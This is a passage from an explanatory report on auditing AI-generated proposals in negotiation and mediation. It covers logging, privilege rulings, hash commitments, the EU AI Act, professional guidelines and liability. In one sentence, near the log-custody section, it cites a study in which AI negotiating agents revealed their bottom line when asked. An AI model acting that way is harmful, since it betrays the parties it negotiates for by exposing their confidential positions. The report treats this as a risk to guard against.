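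The facilitator's objection that P2's delivery schedule is complicated attacks P2, so P2 falls. If B's logistics manager replied that B already uses this schedule for another customer, the reply would attack the objection. With nothing attacking the reply, the objection would fall and P2 would stand again. An auditor who found that the facilitator had withheld P2 anyway could ask her why. In the actual example, B never saw P2 and couldn't reply, so the graph would contain only the unanswered objection.

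*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used such graphs in a system where AI agents negotiate the requirements for new software. In its example of a self-driving car, a safety agent calls for 500 milliseconds to verify sensor data, while an efficiency agent calls for the data to be combined within 30 milliseconds. Other systems might settle on a figure in between without recording which concern took priority. Evaluators scored the graph-based system's justifications 4.32 on average, compared with 3.07 for a version without graphs.

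However, the traces averaged only 40.9% on the paper's measure of completeness, and the negotiators were AI agents with assigned goals. A facilitator who privately favours A won't record that preference in the graph.

### Full logs and records of reliance

It takes less work to record only *material reliance*, which means noting when an AI proposal significantly affects what a negotiator offers, accepts or recommends. For the supply contract, the only entry would be that both companies accepted P1.

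Suppose a trade negotiation produces 200 AI proposals and the delegation relies on 15 of them. Writing a decision and a reason for every proposal, at two minutes each, would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Writing 15 reliance notes, at five minutes each, would take 1 hour and 15 minutes. In either case, the system can fill in the model, settings and candidates automatically, and 200 documents need very little storage.

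| What an investigator wants to know | Full log | Reliance record |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI text reach the agreement? | Shows which text did | Depends on someone reporting it |
| What did the gatekeeper withhold? | Lists it, with her reasons | Nothing |
| Did her choices favour one side over many rounds? | Can reveal a pattern | Nothing |
| Did a draft influence someone who denies it? | Shows whether she opened it first | Nothing |
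| Did anyone prompt another AI tool privately? | Nothing | Depends on someone admitting it |

The reliance record depends on people noticing their own reliance. If the bakery's mediator reads the draft at $9,100 and later proposes $10,000, she may sincerely believe that the price is her own and make no entry. The full log would show that she opened the draft first, though it couldn't prove that the draft changed her mind.

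No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of record in negotiation. A reliance record may be enough for the builder, who uses his own tool and answers only to himself, unless a law or contract requires more. It is a poor choice for a facilitator who filters proposals for two companies, because it would leave out the packages she withholds, which nobody relied on.

The full log has drawbacks besides the time a reviewer spends on it. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a heavily used AI system can generate millions of records, which people can't search without special tools. They recommend keeping personal or sensitive content to a minimum and preferring *metadata*, such as times and version numbers, to the text. That advice is hard to follow here, because an auditor can't compare P1 with P2 without reading them. And if B obtained the full log during the talks, it would see that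 P4 was worth 45 to A, more than A's walk-away point, and could refuse to sign anything else.

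## How can the record be checked without exposing confidential talks?

A log that shows company B how the facilitator filtered its options could also expose company A's walk-away point and the concessions A had considered and dropped. If a mediator ran the system, the log may contain what each party told her in caucus.

Many mediators protect confidential talks by keeping few records and destroying their notes when a case ends. The bakery's builder might never have admitted that he would take $9,000 if he had expected the figure to be kept on file for years. So a log can do harm even if nobody reads it, because people who know about it may say less.

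### Mediation privilege and its exceptions

*Confidentiality* is a duty not to reveal something, while a *privilege* is a right to keep it out of legal proceedings. The owner and the builder can create the duty themselves by promising to keep the log secret, but their promise won't stop a court from ordering someone to hand it over.

The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law for US states, creates a privilege for what people say or write for a mediation. A party can refuse to disclose these communications and can stop anyone else from disclosing them. The mediator has a similar right over her own statements. The privilege is lifted only if all the parties expressly waive it, and the mediator must also agree if the statement was hers. A bill in the Maine Legislature reproduces the act's text with the drafters' notes.

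The drafters argue mainly that people will speak frankly only if nobody can use their words against them later. They also cite critics, including Scott Hughes, whose article is subtitled *The Case for a Mediation Privilege Has Not Been Made*.

An AI draft that the mediator sends to the parties probably counts as her communication. A draft she never showed anyone is a harder case, because the Act's drafters were thinking of statements by people. Putting the inspection report in her prompt doesn't protect it, since the Act doesn't shield evidence that a court could have obtained anyway.

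Mediation privilege does not cover a signed settlement, a threat of violence, or a statement that someone intentionally used to plan or conceal a crime. It also does not cover evidence about a malpractice complaint against the mediator, the exception most likely to force disclosure of a log of withheld proposals.

A party who wants to undo a mediated contract faces a stricter test. At a private (*in camera*) hearing, the party must show the judge that the evidence isn't available elsewhere and that the need for it substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality. Even then, the court may admit only the portion it needs.

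But the court can't compel the mediator to provide that evidence in a contract case. If she has the only copy of the log, a party could pass the test and still not get it. The same bar applies if the bakery's owner sues her own lawyer for malpractice during the mediation, but not to a complaint against the mediator herself.

The European Union's 2008 Mediation Directive, which covers cross-border civil and commercial disputes, protects mediators more than the parties. Unless the parties agree otherwise, courts can't compel mediators, or people who help administer a mediation, to give evidence about it. There are exceptions for overriding public policy, such as protecting children or preventing harm to a person, and for disclosing the settlement when needed to enforce it. Member states can adopt stricter rules. The directive doesn't give the same protection to a log on a party's laptop. To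 qualify for that protection, an AI supplier would have to argue that it helped administer the mediation.

Companies A and B may have no mediation privilege at all, because they are negotiating a new contract and have no dispute to mediate.

### Court rulings on AI chats

When one side uses a private tool, its lawyers would probably turn to two older American protections. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. The *work-product doctrine* covers material that people prepare for litigation. Since February 2026, several courts have ruled on whether either covers a conversation with a chatbot.

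In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a company executive under investigation for fraud, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Heppner had also acted on his own initiative, so the reports weren't his lawyers' work product, and sending them to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged.

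Rakoff added that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* points out that Rakoff also did not have to rule on closed business systems that keep a customer's data separate.

On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached a different result in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The defendants wanted information about how a woman representing herself had used AI. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work-Product Protection* reports that Patti denied the request and called AI programs "tools, not persons". According to Smith Haughey Rice & Roegge's *Are AI Conversations Protected Like Lawyer Conversations?*, he held that typing material into ChatGPT did not give up work-product protection,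 because a party gives it up by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

Two state courts followed in June. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), New York judge Rhonda Fischer entirely blocked subpoenas to an AI company for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). A day earlier, a Texas judge had protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman who had lawyers, because the state's rule covers material prepared by a party as well as by counsel. The judge still ordered disclosure of the documents the plaintiff had shared with ChatGPT, including confidential ones obtained from the other side.

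A November 2026 ruling comes closest to the problem of filtering. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes the lawsuit, over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, in which the historian Naomi Oreskes was an expert witness for an environmental group. Her team used GPT-4o to select which documents she would read, and she testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". Judge Vernon Oliver held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so the group had to disclose them by 18 December. The group had already told its opponent that it hadn't stored the experimental prompts, so it couldn't hand over a complete record.

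These decisions would affect the people in the bakery dispute differently. The builder represents himself, so *Warner* and *Assini* would help him protect the prompts he wrote to prepare his case. The owner has a lawyer, but if she consulted a consumer chatbot without her lawyer telling her to, a court that followed *Heppner* could make her hand over the conversation. Work-product protection probably wouldn't cover either company's drafts of a supply contract, because such a contract is ordinary business.

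All these decisions come from trial courts, and none concerns a mediator's log or a tool that two sides share. Spencer Fane also notes that an opponent can overcome work-product protection by showing substantial need and undue hardship. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) advises that business accounts with limits on training and retention can support a claim of confidentiality but do not create a privilege.

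### Freedom-of-information requests

Governments also have to consider public requests for records. In March 2025, the UK released records of how its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had used ChatGPT in his work, including questions about AI uptake and media appearances. The government had at first refused *New Scientist* magazine's request for the records, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information*. Another requester then asked for the official prompts of all ministers in Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In *ChatGPT history of ministers in DSIT* (2025), the department confirmed that it held some.

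In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, has since said that freedom of information law covers both the prompts and the outputs when staff use AI for work. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it whenever a request covers them. The authority should also move official material into its own records system and set retention periods. It can't withhold a document just because it is inaccurate, so a rejected draft that cites an invented treaty article is as open to a request as a sound one.

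The authority may still be able to refuse to disclose the record. UK law has exemptions for information that would harm international relations or commercial interests, though officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. A trade ministry that logs 200 drafts should expect to have to defend withholding them.

None of these British requests concerned a negotiation, but people have begun to ask about the prompts behind particular documents. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation published its reply to one such request as *AI Prompts used in Regulatory systems mapping report* (2026).

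When records are kept only briefly, there can be very little to disclose. In response to a request, the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reported no logged visits to ChatGPT by ministers from government devices in the period covered. The government keeps those access logs for six months, and they don't cover ministers' own phones.

### Deletion and sealed retention

The simplest way to keep a log from leaking is to delete it. *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin's March 2026 presentation at UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, describes MAIA, a tool that the Singapore International Mediation Centre launched in 2024 to help prepare cases. MAIA runs on private servers and erases the data after five minutes of inactivity. It works only from documents that the parties upload. It writes chronologies, tabulates where the parties agree and differ, and drafts initial settlement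 agreements for lawyers to revise. Professionals check all its output before use.

Deletion works well for a chronology, because the parties still have the source documents and can check each date. It works less well for a settlement draft, because if the system has erased its original and nobody saved a copy, an investigator can't tell what the mediator changed. Those changes matter to McLaughlin's question of whether a mediator who presents an AI's settlement structure without material changes is still only preparing or has intervened in the dispute.

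Deletion can also conflict with a duty to preserve evidence. Mondaq advises American employers who anticipate litigation to preserve AI prompts, outputs and activity logs. Parties to a mediation often expect to go to court if it fails, so their lawyers should determine whether such a duty applies before choosing a tool that erases its data.

*Sealed retention* keeps the whole log but lets nobody read it until a defined event occurs. In *Heppner*, for example, the government already had the 31 documents but agreed to set them apart and not inspect them until the judge ruled on privilege. Heppner's lawyers listed the documents, so everyone knew what was under seal. The arrangement protected the documents only until the ruling, and a court order could open a sealed negotiation log in the same way.

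The parties have to choose carefully which event opens the log. If both companies must consent, A can block an inquiry into a facilitator who favoured A. If either company can open the log at will, B might do so because it regrets the price, or because it wants to learn A's walk-away point before next year's talks. A reasonable compromise would let either company file a specific written complaint, and an outsider would then read the relevant entries without showing them to either company. The Uniform Mediation Act's private hearing works similarly, and the Act's limit on how much evidence the court admits is worth copying.

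Mediators can also put less information into the system. *The Role of AI in Mediation* (South, 2025) recommends anonymising sensitive data, using private or locally hosted systems, and getting the parties' consent. Anonymising helps keep information from outsiders but does little to keep it from the other party, because the bakery's lawyer would know at once who "Party B" was and what he would accept.

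### Hash commitments

The holder of a sealed log could still change an entry before anyone opened it. *Hash commitments* let the parties detect this without reading the log. They rely on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

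For the supply contract, it would work like this:

1. The system writes an entry, such as the full text of package P2 and the time.
2. It generates a long random value for that entry alone.
3. It combines the previous fingerprint, the random value and the entry, and calculates a new fingerprint from all three.
4. It sends the new fingerprint to both companies at once. The entry and the random value stay under seal.
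5. If an auditor later opens the entry, she repeats the calculation and compares the result with the fingerprint the companies saved.

In symbols, the fingerprint of entry number i is

fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function, rᵢ the random value and eᵢ the entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous fingerprint. With invented and shortened values, part of the log might look like this:

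| Sealed entry | Sealed random value | Fingerprint sent to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, text of P2 | 83f1… | a41c… |
| 10:02, text of P3 | 5be0… | 09d7… |
| 10:31, P2 withheld, "Delivery schedule is complicated" | c72a… | e6b3… |

Suppose B complains a year later, and the facilitator replaces her reason with "A's warehouse cannot take these deliveries". The auditor's calculation no longer gives e6b3…, so she knows that someone changed the entry. She can check the entry without opening P3, because the calculation needs only P3's fingerprint, which both companies already have.

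Including the previous fingerprint fixes the order of the entries, so the facilitator can't insert an entry later without changing every fingerprint after it. It also lets A and B check that they received the same history by comparing only their latest fingerprints. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking fingerprints this way to prove when a digital document existed.

The random value prevents people from working out an entry by guessing. Suppose the bakery mediator's system made a fingerprint of the entry "Proposed price: $9,100" without one. The owner's lawyer could calculate the fingerprints for all 6,001 whole-dollar prices from $8,000 to $14,000, and a laptop would find the match in well under a second. An entry limited to "passed" or "withheld" would take at most two guesses. If the system added a 256-bit random value, she would also have to guess that value from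 about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. Each entry needs its own random value because opening an entry reveals it, and she could use a shared value to guess the other entries.

Even then, the fingerprints show how many entries there are and when the system made them. If B receives six fingerprints at 10:02 and two packages at 10:40, it may guess that the facilitator withheld four. The companies may want that, since it gives B a reason to ask questions. But in a mediation, the other party could infer from a burst of entries just after a caucus that something important was said there. The system could hide this by sending fingerprints at fixed times and adding blank entries.

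A matching fingerprint shows that an entry hasn't changed since it was recorded, but not that the entry is true. If the facilitator enters a false reason at 10:31 and leaves it unchanged, the fingerprint will still match. A match also doesn't show that the log is complete, because prompts she tried on her phone never reached the system. If the holder destroys the text of P2, the companies can use the fingerprint to show that an entry is missing, but they can't recover what it said.

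### Who holds the log and who reads it

Since the parties depend on someone to keep the entries, the choice of holder matters as much as the fingerprints do.

| Holder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each side | Nobody else needs to be trusted | A full copy gives each side the other's secrets |
| The neutral | She already knows what the parties told her | She holds the evidence about her own conduct |
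| An institution, such as a mediation centre | It can outlast any one mediator and compare many cases | It has a reputation to protect, and one breach could expose many disputes |
| An outside auditor bound to secrecy | She took no part in the talks | She costs money and is one more person who could leak |

Each side can safely hold the log of its own private tool. For a shared tool or a mediator's tool, each side should hold only the fingerprints and the proposals it received. Leaving the rest of the log with the neutral is convenient but risky for a party with a complaint, because the Act often protects the neutral from having to produce it.

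An institution could store the log encrypted without being able to read it alone. The key can be split into three parts so that opening the log requires any two of them. If A, B and the institution each hold one part, B and the institution can open the log over A's objection. A and B could also open it together, so this arrangement is unsuitable for caucus material, which neither party should see. For that material, the key could be split into two parts, both required, with one held by the institution and the other by the auditor.

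The auditor's report can also reveal confidential information. Suppose she tells B only that the facilitator withheld a package that was acceptable to both companies and better for B. Even without figures, B now knows that A would have taken less. This matters much more if the companies negotiate every spring than if they never deal with each other again. The auditor could report the finding to the institution first, which could discipline the facilitator or remove her from future cases. B would then get no remedy for the contract it signed unless it learned more.

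She also shouldn't give the parties a chatbot that can search the log. McLaughlin cites a study of more than 180,000 automated negotiations in which AI agents disclosed their bottom line when asked.

Complaints alone won't catch every slanted facilitator, because a company that never learns of a better package has no reason to complain. An institution could also audit cases at random. If it audited one case in 20 and a facilitator slanted 30 cases, the chance that at least one of them was audited would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The companies would have to agree to this before the talks, and they should know that an auditor may read their secrets even if nobody has complained.

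### Retention periods and leaks

The log should be kept for at least as long as someone can bring a claim based on it. In most US states, a company has four years to sue over a breached contract for the sale of goods, and in England most contract claims expire after six years. Scotland's access logs, which are kept for six months, would be deleted long before either deadline.

The longer the log is kept, the more likely it is to leak. If the chance of a breach is 1% a year, it is about 4% over four years and nearly 10% over ten. The harm from a leak can also change over time. The builder's $9,000 figure is of little use to anyone once the owner has paid him. A government's fallback position on a border may stay sensitive for decades, and a rebel commander could be in danger from his own fighters if they learned what he had offered in caucus. Peace mediators therefore have a stronger case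 for early deletion than commercial facilitators do, even though deleting the log early leaves less to audit.

Hash commitments can make a leak worse. A negotiator can usually call a leaked document a forgery, but if its random value leaks too, anyone who has the fingerprints can prove that the text matches the log. The holder should therefore store the random values separately from the entries.

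When the period ends, the holder should destroy both, unless a complaint is still open. The companies can keep their fingerprints, because without the random values, nobody can use the fingerprints to confirm a guess about an entry's contents.

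## What do laws and professional rules require, and who answers for failures?

Companies A and B have a sealed log only because they agreed to keep one. Few laws require anyone to review or record AI proposals in a negotiation. Professional bodies have published plenty of guidance, but it is binding only when a contract, a court or a body with disciplinary powers makes it so.

### When the EU AI Act applies

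The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI that helps a judge interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (settling disputes outside court). Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, narrows the second category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

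Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI used in arbitration would usually be classified as high-risk because an arbitrator's award binds the parties. AI used in mediation typically would not, because the outcome of mediation does not in itself bind them. A tool that drafts an arbitrator's award would therefore be high-risk, while the bakery mediator's tool probably wouldn't be, even if both ran on the same language model.

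The distinction is blurry. The mediator can't impose $11,000 on the owner or the builder, but once they both sign, they have a binding contract. Some countries also let the parties turn a mediated settlement into a court order or an arbitral award. The Commission's draft leaves the question of legal effects to each member state's law, so the same tool could be classified differently in two countries.

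A supplier can't take a tool out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what the tool is for. The Act exempts some tools that only do narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting incoming claims by subject. If a supplier splits one system into several harmless-looking modules, the Commission would assess them together.

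Tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside this category. For example, the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator gives one party a simulated decision for its own planning, so it appears to fall outside even though a neutral body supplies it. Ordinary bargaining is also outside, because Companies A and B have no dispute to resolve when they negotiate a new supply contract. The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and doesn't include treaty talks.

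The Commission took comments on its draft until 23 July 2026. Even a final version would be guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act can cover people outside the EU if someone uses the AI system's output inside it, but Wolters Kluwer points out that the draft leaves the Act's geographical reach in arbitration unresolved, including whether one European party would be enough.

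### Logs and oversight under the Act

If a dispute-resolution tool is high-risk, four articles of the 2024 text matter most for review and records.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Supplier | Design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
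| 19 | Supplier | Keep the automatic logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Organisation or professional using the system | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it; keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months; tell people when the system helps make decisions about them |

The last duty in the table protects human beings but not companies, so in an arbitration the builder would have a right to know about the system and company B would not.

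These duties require a less detailed record than the twelve-field log. Article 12 mainly covers events that help someone spot risks and monitor the system. It doesn't explicitly require the facilitator to save all six packages or explain why she withheld P2. Six months is also far shorter than the usual deadlines for suing over a contract.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. But the trial in Pakistan with physicians trained to use AI suggests that a supplier can make reviewers aware of this bias without making them much better at catching errors.

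None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes dispute resolution.

If a supplier puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An arbitration centre could therefore buy a drafting tool in November 2027 and, if nobody changed its design significantly, use it for years without these duties applying. Replacing the language model inside it might count as a significant change, but the amended text doesn't include that example.

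Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Because the fines go to public authorities, a party that signed a bad deal would have to seek compensation another way.

### What professional guides ask of mediators and arbitrators

Most of the guidance covers people who use AI to resolve disputes. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) lists possible uses, risks and ways to manage them, and includes a sample statement for disclosing AI use. According to Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026), the guidelines address parties, their representatives and mediation institutions as well as mediators.

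They don't cover software that works from fixed rules, so they wouldn't apply to a mediator who used a program like the Pocket Negotiator to calculate packages. Such a program can steer people too.

The most practical guide is the Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators*, published in 2026 with the Singapore Academy of Law and Microsoft. It includes sample prompts for each stage of a mediation. The guide recommends business versions of AI tools over free ones, which is sensible for confidentiality, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells AI tools.

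The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) is only two pages long. In the United States, the Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* gives mediators a short list of things to do and avoid. The *AAAi Standards*, from the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR), cover neutrals, lawyers and institutions. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) gives the most detail on procedure in its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025).

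NCTDR and ICODR, two groups that specialise in online dispute resolution, issued standards in 2022 and guidance on AI in 2026, according to UMass Amherst (2026). The table compares what these guides ask for.

| Guide | Who reviews the AI's output | What to disclose | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Mediation Centre | The mediator, before relying on it or sharing it | AI use, where rules or the parties' agreement require it; openness is the better choice in unclear cases | Significant prompts, and material reliance on AI where other rules require it |
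| Family Mediation Council | The mediator, by hand | The tool and any data storage, with clients' consent | No duty to keep prompts or outputs |
| Virginia Judicial System | The mediator | Technology that may substantively affect the process, in advance and with informed consent | No duty to keep prompts or outputs |
| AAA-ICDR | Neutrals and lawyers, against the evidence and legal sources | How AI informs the neutral's process | No duty to keep prompts or outputs |
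| Ciarb | The arbitrator, independently | The arbitrator's planned use, so that the parties can comment or object | Decisions about the use of AI, in a procedural order |
| NCTDR and ICODR | A human throughout, with the practitioner responsible | When the practitioner uses AI | Under the 2022 standards, a traceable path to the outcome |

The guides all call for a person to check AI output, and they usually assign the job to the neutral who uses the tool. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot* observes that the "human in the loop" in mediation is the mediator herself, not a separate reviewer. A second reviewer is therefore unlikely unless the parties ask for one. None of the guides specifies what share of errors a reviewer should catch or describes how to test her.

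Following the Singapore guide would have prevented the bakery mediator's leak, because she could have typed the builder's $9,000 figure into an AI system only with his consent and under a clear, audited business arrangement. The guide also advises mediators not to ask AI what settlement is "fair". Its sample prompt for a stalled negotiation requests at least ten options, with no ranking or recommendation, and the mediator chooses which to raise. This avoids anchoring the parties to a price. But if she raises three of the ten, the guide has no instruction to keep the other seven. She also decides which prompts are significant enough to keep.

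The 2022 online standards go further, calling for platforms that outsiders can audit and, when AI plays a part, for human oversight of whether the path to an outcome is traceable. This could reasonably include the packages a gatekeeper withheld, but the wording is unclear on that point. NCTDR's *ISO publishes new standard on ODR* reports that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted these standards in full as principles in its own standard, ISO 32122. ISO 32122 is voluntary and covers online disputes in e-commerce, so neither a peace mediator nor companies A and B would have to follow it.

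### The disagreement over disclosure

The guides differ more on disclosure. Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* describes three views among practitioners. The most common is that a neutral who uses AI only as a support tool needn't mention it, much as lawyers don't announce their proofreading software. Others think a general statement is good practice because it builds confidence. A third group would require disclosure when AI affects analysis or decisions, for example by predicting the outcome of a case.

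The differences between these views matter less for AI proposals than for proofreading. Under the strictest view, and probably under the Virginia guide too, a mediator who shows the parties a package written by an AI system should disclose where it came from, because it can affect what they sign. It is less clear whether she should disclose a draft that she reads but doesn't show them, since it may still influence the price she proposes.

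A party's power to object also varies. Under the Virginia guide, parties can opt out of mediation if any technology makes them uncomfortable. Ciarb gives them more control, because arbitrators should not use a tool if the parties disagree about it. A party might object to a useful tool just to slow the case down, but an arbitrator can usually manage without it.

### How guidance becomes binding

Ciarb supplies a template agreement that parties can use to write guidance into their contract. In one clause, the parties promise not to obtain inaccurate output through prompts "aimed at obtaining a desired outcome". In another, they agree to cooperate if the arbitrators investigate a use of AI, including by disclosing prompts so that the arbitrators can try to reproduce the output.

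A and B could adapt both clauses for their supply talks. The first would forbid the worst kind of private re-prompting by the facilitator, but it wouldn't cover every case, because each package could be accurate and still favour A. A and B should also require the facilitator to save the output itself, since rerunning the prompt may not reproduce it.

A professional body can also enforce its rules. Mediators appointed by the Singapore Mediation Centre must follow its code of conduct and disciplinary rules. The centre's AI guide leaves those rules in place, so a mediator who shared the builder's secret through a chatbot could face a complaint for breaking confidentiality, even if the code doesn't mention AI. According to Slaw, most codes of conduct for mediators and arbitrators contain little or nothing about AI.

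### From the negotiator to the principal

Suppose company B's lawyer uses a private AI tool that suggests package P2. She skims the proposal, dismisses it and advises B to accept P1. B gets a deal worth $45,000 instead of $60,000 and later finds P2 in her files.

B can't blame the software instead of its lawyer. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must understand the limits of their AI tools and check the output as closely as the tool and task require. But B must show that a reasonably careful lawyer would have raised P2, and that its own lawyer's failure to do so caused the $15,000 loss.

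The second part is difficult because P2 also needed A's agreement. English courts can award damages in proportion to the chance that a third party would have agreed. If q is that chance and L the loss, B receives

q × L

A 40% chance would give B $6,000, and an 80% chance would give it $12,000. Many American courts instead ask whether the better result was more likely than not. Under that test, B would receive nothing at 40% and the full $15,000 at 80%.

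A record of the AI's estimates would help B. P2 was worth 70 to A, well above A's walk-away point of 40, so A had good reason to accept it if nothing better was on offer. A's lawyers would reply that A preferred P1 and would have held out for it.

If a sales manager makes a mistake while negotiating for her employer, the company is more likely to discipline her than to sue her. A diplomat answers to a minister, who answers to a parliament or a president, and citizens who suffer from a bad treaty can rarely sue any of them. In both cases, the record matters mostly for internal reviews and public inquiries.

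### The mediator's duties and immunity

A mediator owes both sides impartiality and confidentiality, and these duties don't pass to the software she uses. The Singapore Mediation Centre says the mediator owes duties of neutrality, confidentiality and good faith, which generative AI can't owe.

These rules can be hard to enforce in court. In *Wagshal v. Foster* (1994), a US federal appeals court held that a court-appointed neutral was immune, as a judge would be, from damages claims over his official duties. The reasoning is that neutrals couldn't do their work if every disappointed party could sue them. Some states grant similar immunity by statute.

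A private mediator may have no such immunity, but she can protect herself by contract. The American Arbitration Association's mediation procedures exclude liability for both the mediator and the association. Local law determines how far a court will honour such a clause, and courts are generally less willing to protect someone who acted dishonestly. A facilitator who deliberately hid P2 to help A would therefore be in a weaker position than one who overlooked it.

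United Nations mediators are harder to sue because UN officials have legal immunity for their official acts, unless the organisation waives it. A rebel group that signed a bad ceasefire relying on an AI summary could complain to the UN but would have little chance of suing the mediator.

A mediator who is immune from damages can still lose work, because a centre can stop giving her cases and a court can remove her from its list. Neither step recovers the $15,000 the company lost.

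### Institutions and suppliers

Sixteen arbitral institutions want responsibility for AI-assisted decisions to stay with the tribunal, because the tribunal decides the case and the institution usually handles the administration. Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) describes the letter they sent to the European Commission on 23 July 2026, in which they objected that the draft guidelines treat institutions as the bodies that resolve disputes.

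This point is fair when an arbitrator decides on her own to use a chatbot, but weaker when the institution supplies the tool. The American Arbitration Association, one of the signatories, offers an AI Arbitrator that analyses the parties' claims and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and issue. That arbitrator didn't choose the model or write its standing instructions. If the drafts consistently favoured large companies, the association could detect the pattern across hundreds of cases more easily than an arbitrator who saw only her own.

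The association's own AAA-ICDR standards partly reflect this. They call on institutions to make people responsible for AI throughout their processes, choose outside suppliers carefully and keep assessing them. They don't specify what compensation, if any, a party would receive if an institution failed to do so.

An institution may also have to answer for what its software tells people directly. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case was a small consumer claim, but a mediation centre could face a similar argument if its chatbot told the builder that he had no right to sue.

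The company that made the language model usually has the strongest contractual protection. For example, OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the last 12 months' fees. A large ministry might negotiate better terms, but the builder can only accept or decline the standard terms.

European product law is unlikely to fill this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers harm such as injury and property damage, not money lost through a bad bargain alone. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

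### When a party can undo a settlement

Instead of seeking damages, B could try to escape the contract. Courts require a recognised ground for this, and it isn't enough that a better settlement was possible. Each fault in an AI proposal requires a different ground.

| What went wrong | Possible ground | What the party would need |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery price rests on a code section that doesn't exist | Both sides shared a mistake about something basic to the deal | The draft with the citation, and evidence that both sides relied on it |
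| The clause about the second shop exceeded the lawyer's mandate | The lawyer had no authority to agree to it | The owner's written instructions, and what the builder knew of them |
| The facilitator weakened A's delivery promise and told B that nothing had changed | Misrepresentation | The wording before and after, and her message to B |
| The facilitator hid P2, P3 and P4 to help A | Fraud, if A took part; otherwise perhaps a serious breach of her duties | All six packages, her reasons, and any messages between her and A |
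| The mediator's draft leaked the builder's $9,000 | Breach of confidence, though this is more likely to support a claim against her than to undo the deal | The inputs, the prompt and the time the owner's lawyer saw the draft |

Even a strong record may not release a party from a term she never approved. If the owner lets her lawyer appear to have full authority, some courts will hold her to the clause about the second shop. In American law, a contract can also remain binding despite a third person's lie if the other party relied on it in good faith and had no reason to know of the lie. If A knew nothing of the facilitator's edit, it might keep the deal and leave B to pursue the facilitator.

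A party that knew it was guessing also has a weak claim of mistake, so labels shift some of the risk to the reader even as they protect him. The builder could hardly say that he had relied on the code section if the draft was labeled as having unchecked citations.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets separate rules for treaties. A state can object to being bound if it was wrong about a fact essential to its consent, unless it contributed to the error or should have noticed it. A state whose delegation relied on its own faulty AI summary would therefore probably fail to meet this standard. Fraud by another negotiating state is a separate ground for objecting. A state usually can't escape a treaty because its negotiator ignored a specific limit on her authority, unless it had told the other states about that limit beforehand.

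### Article 5 of the Singapore Convention

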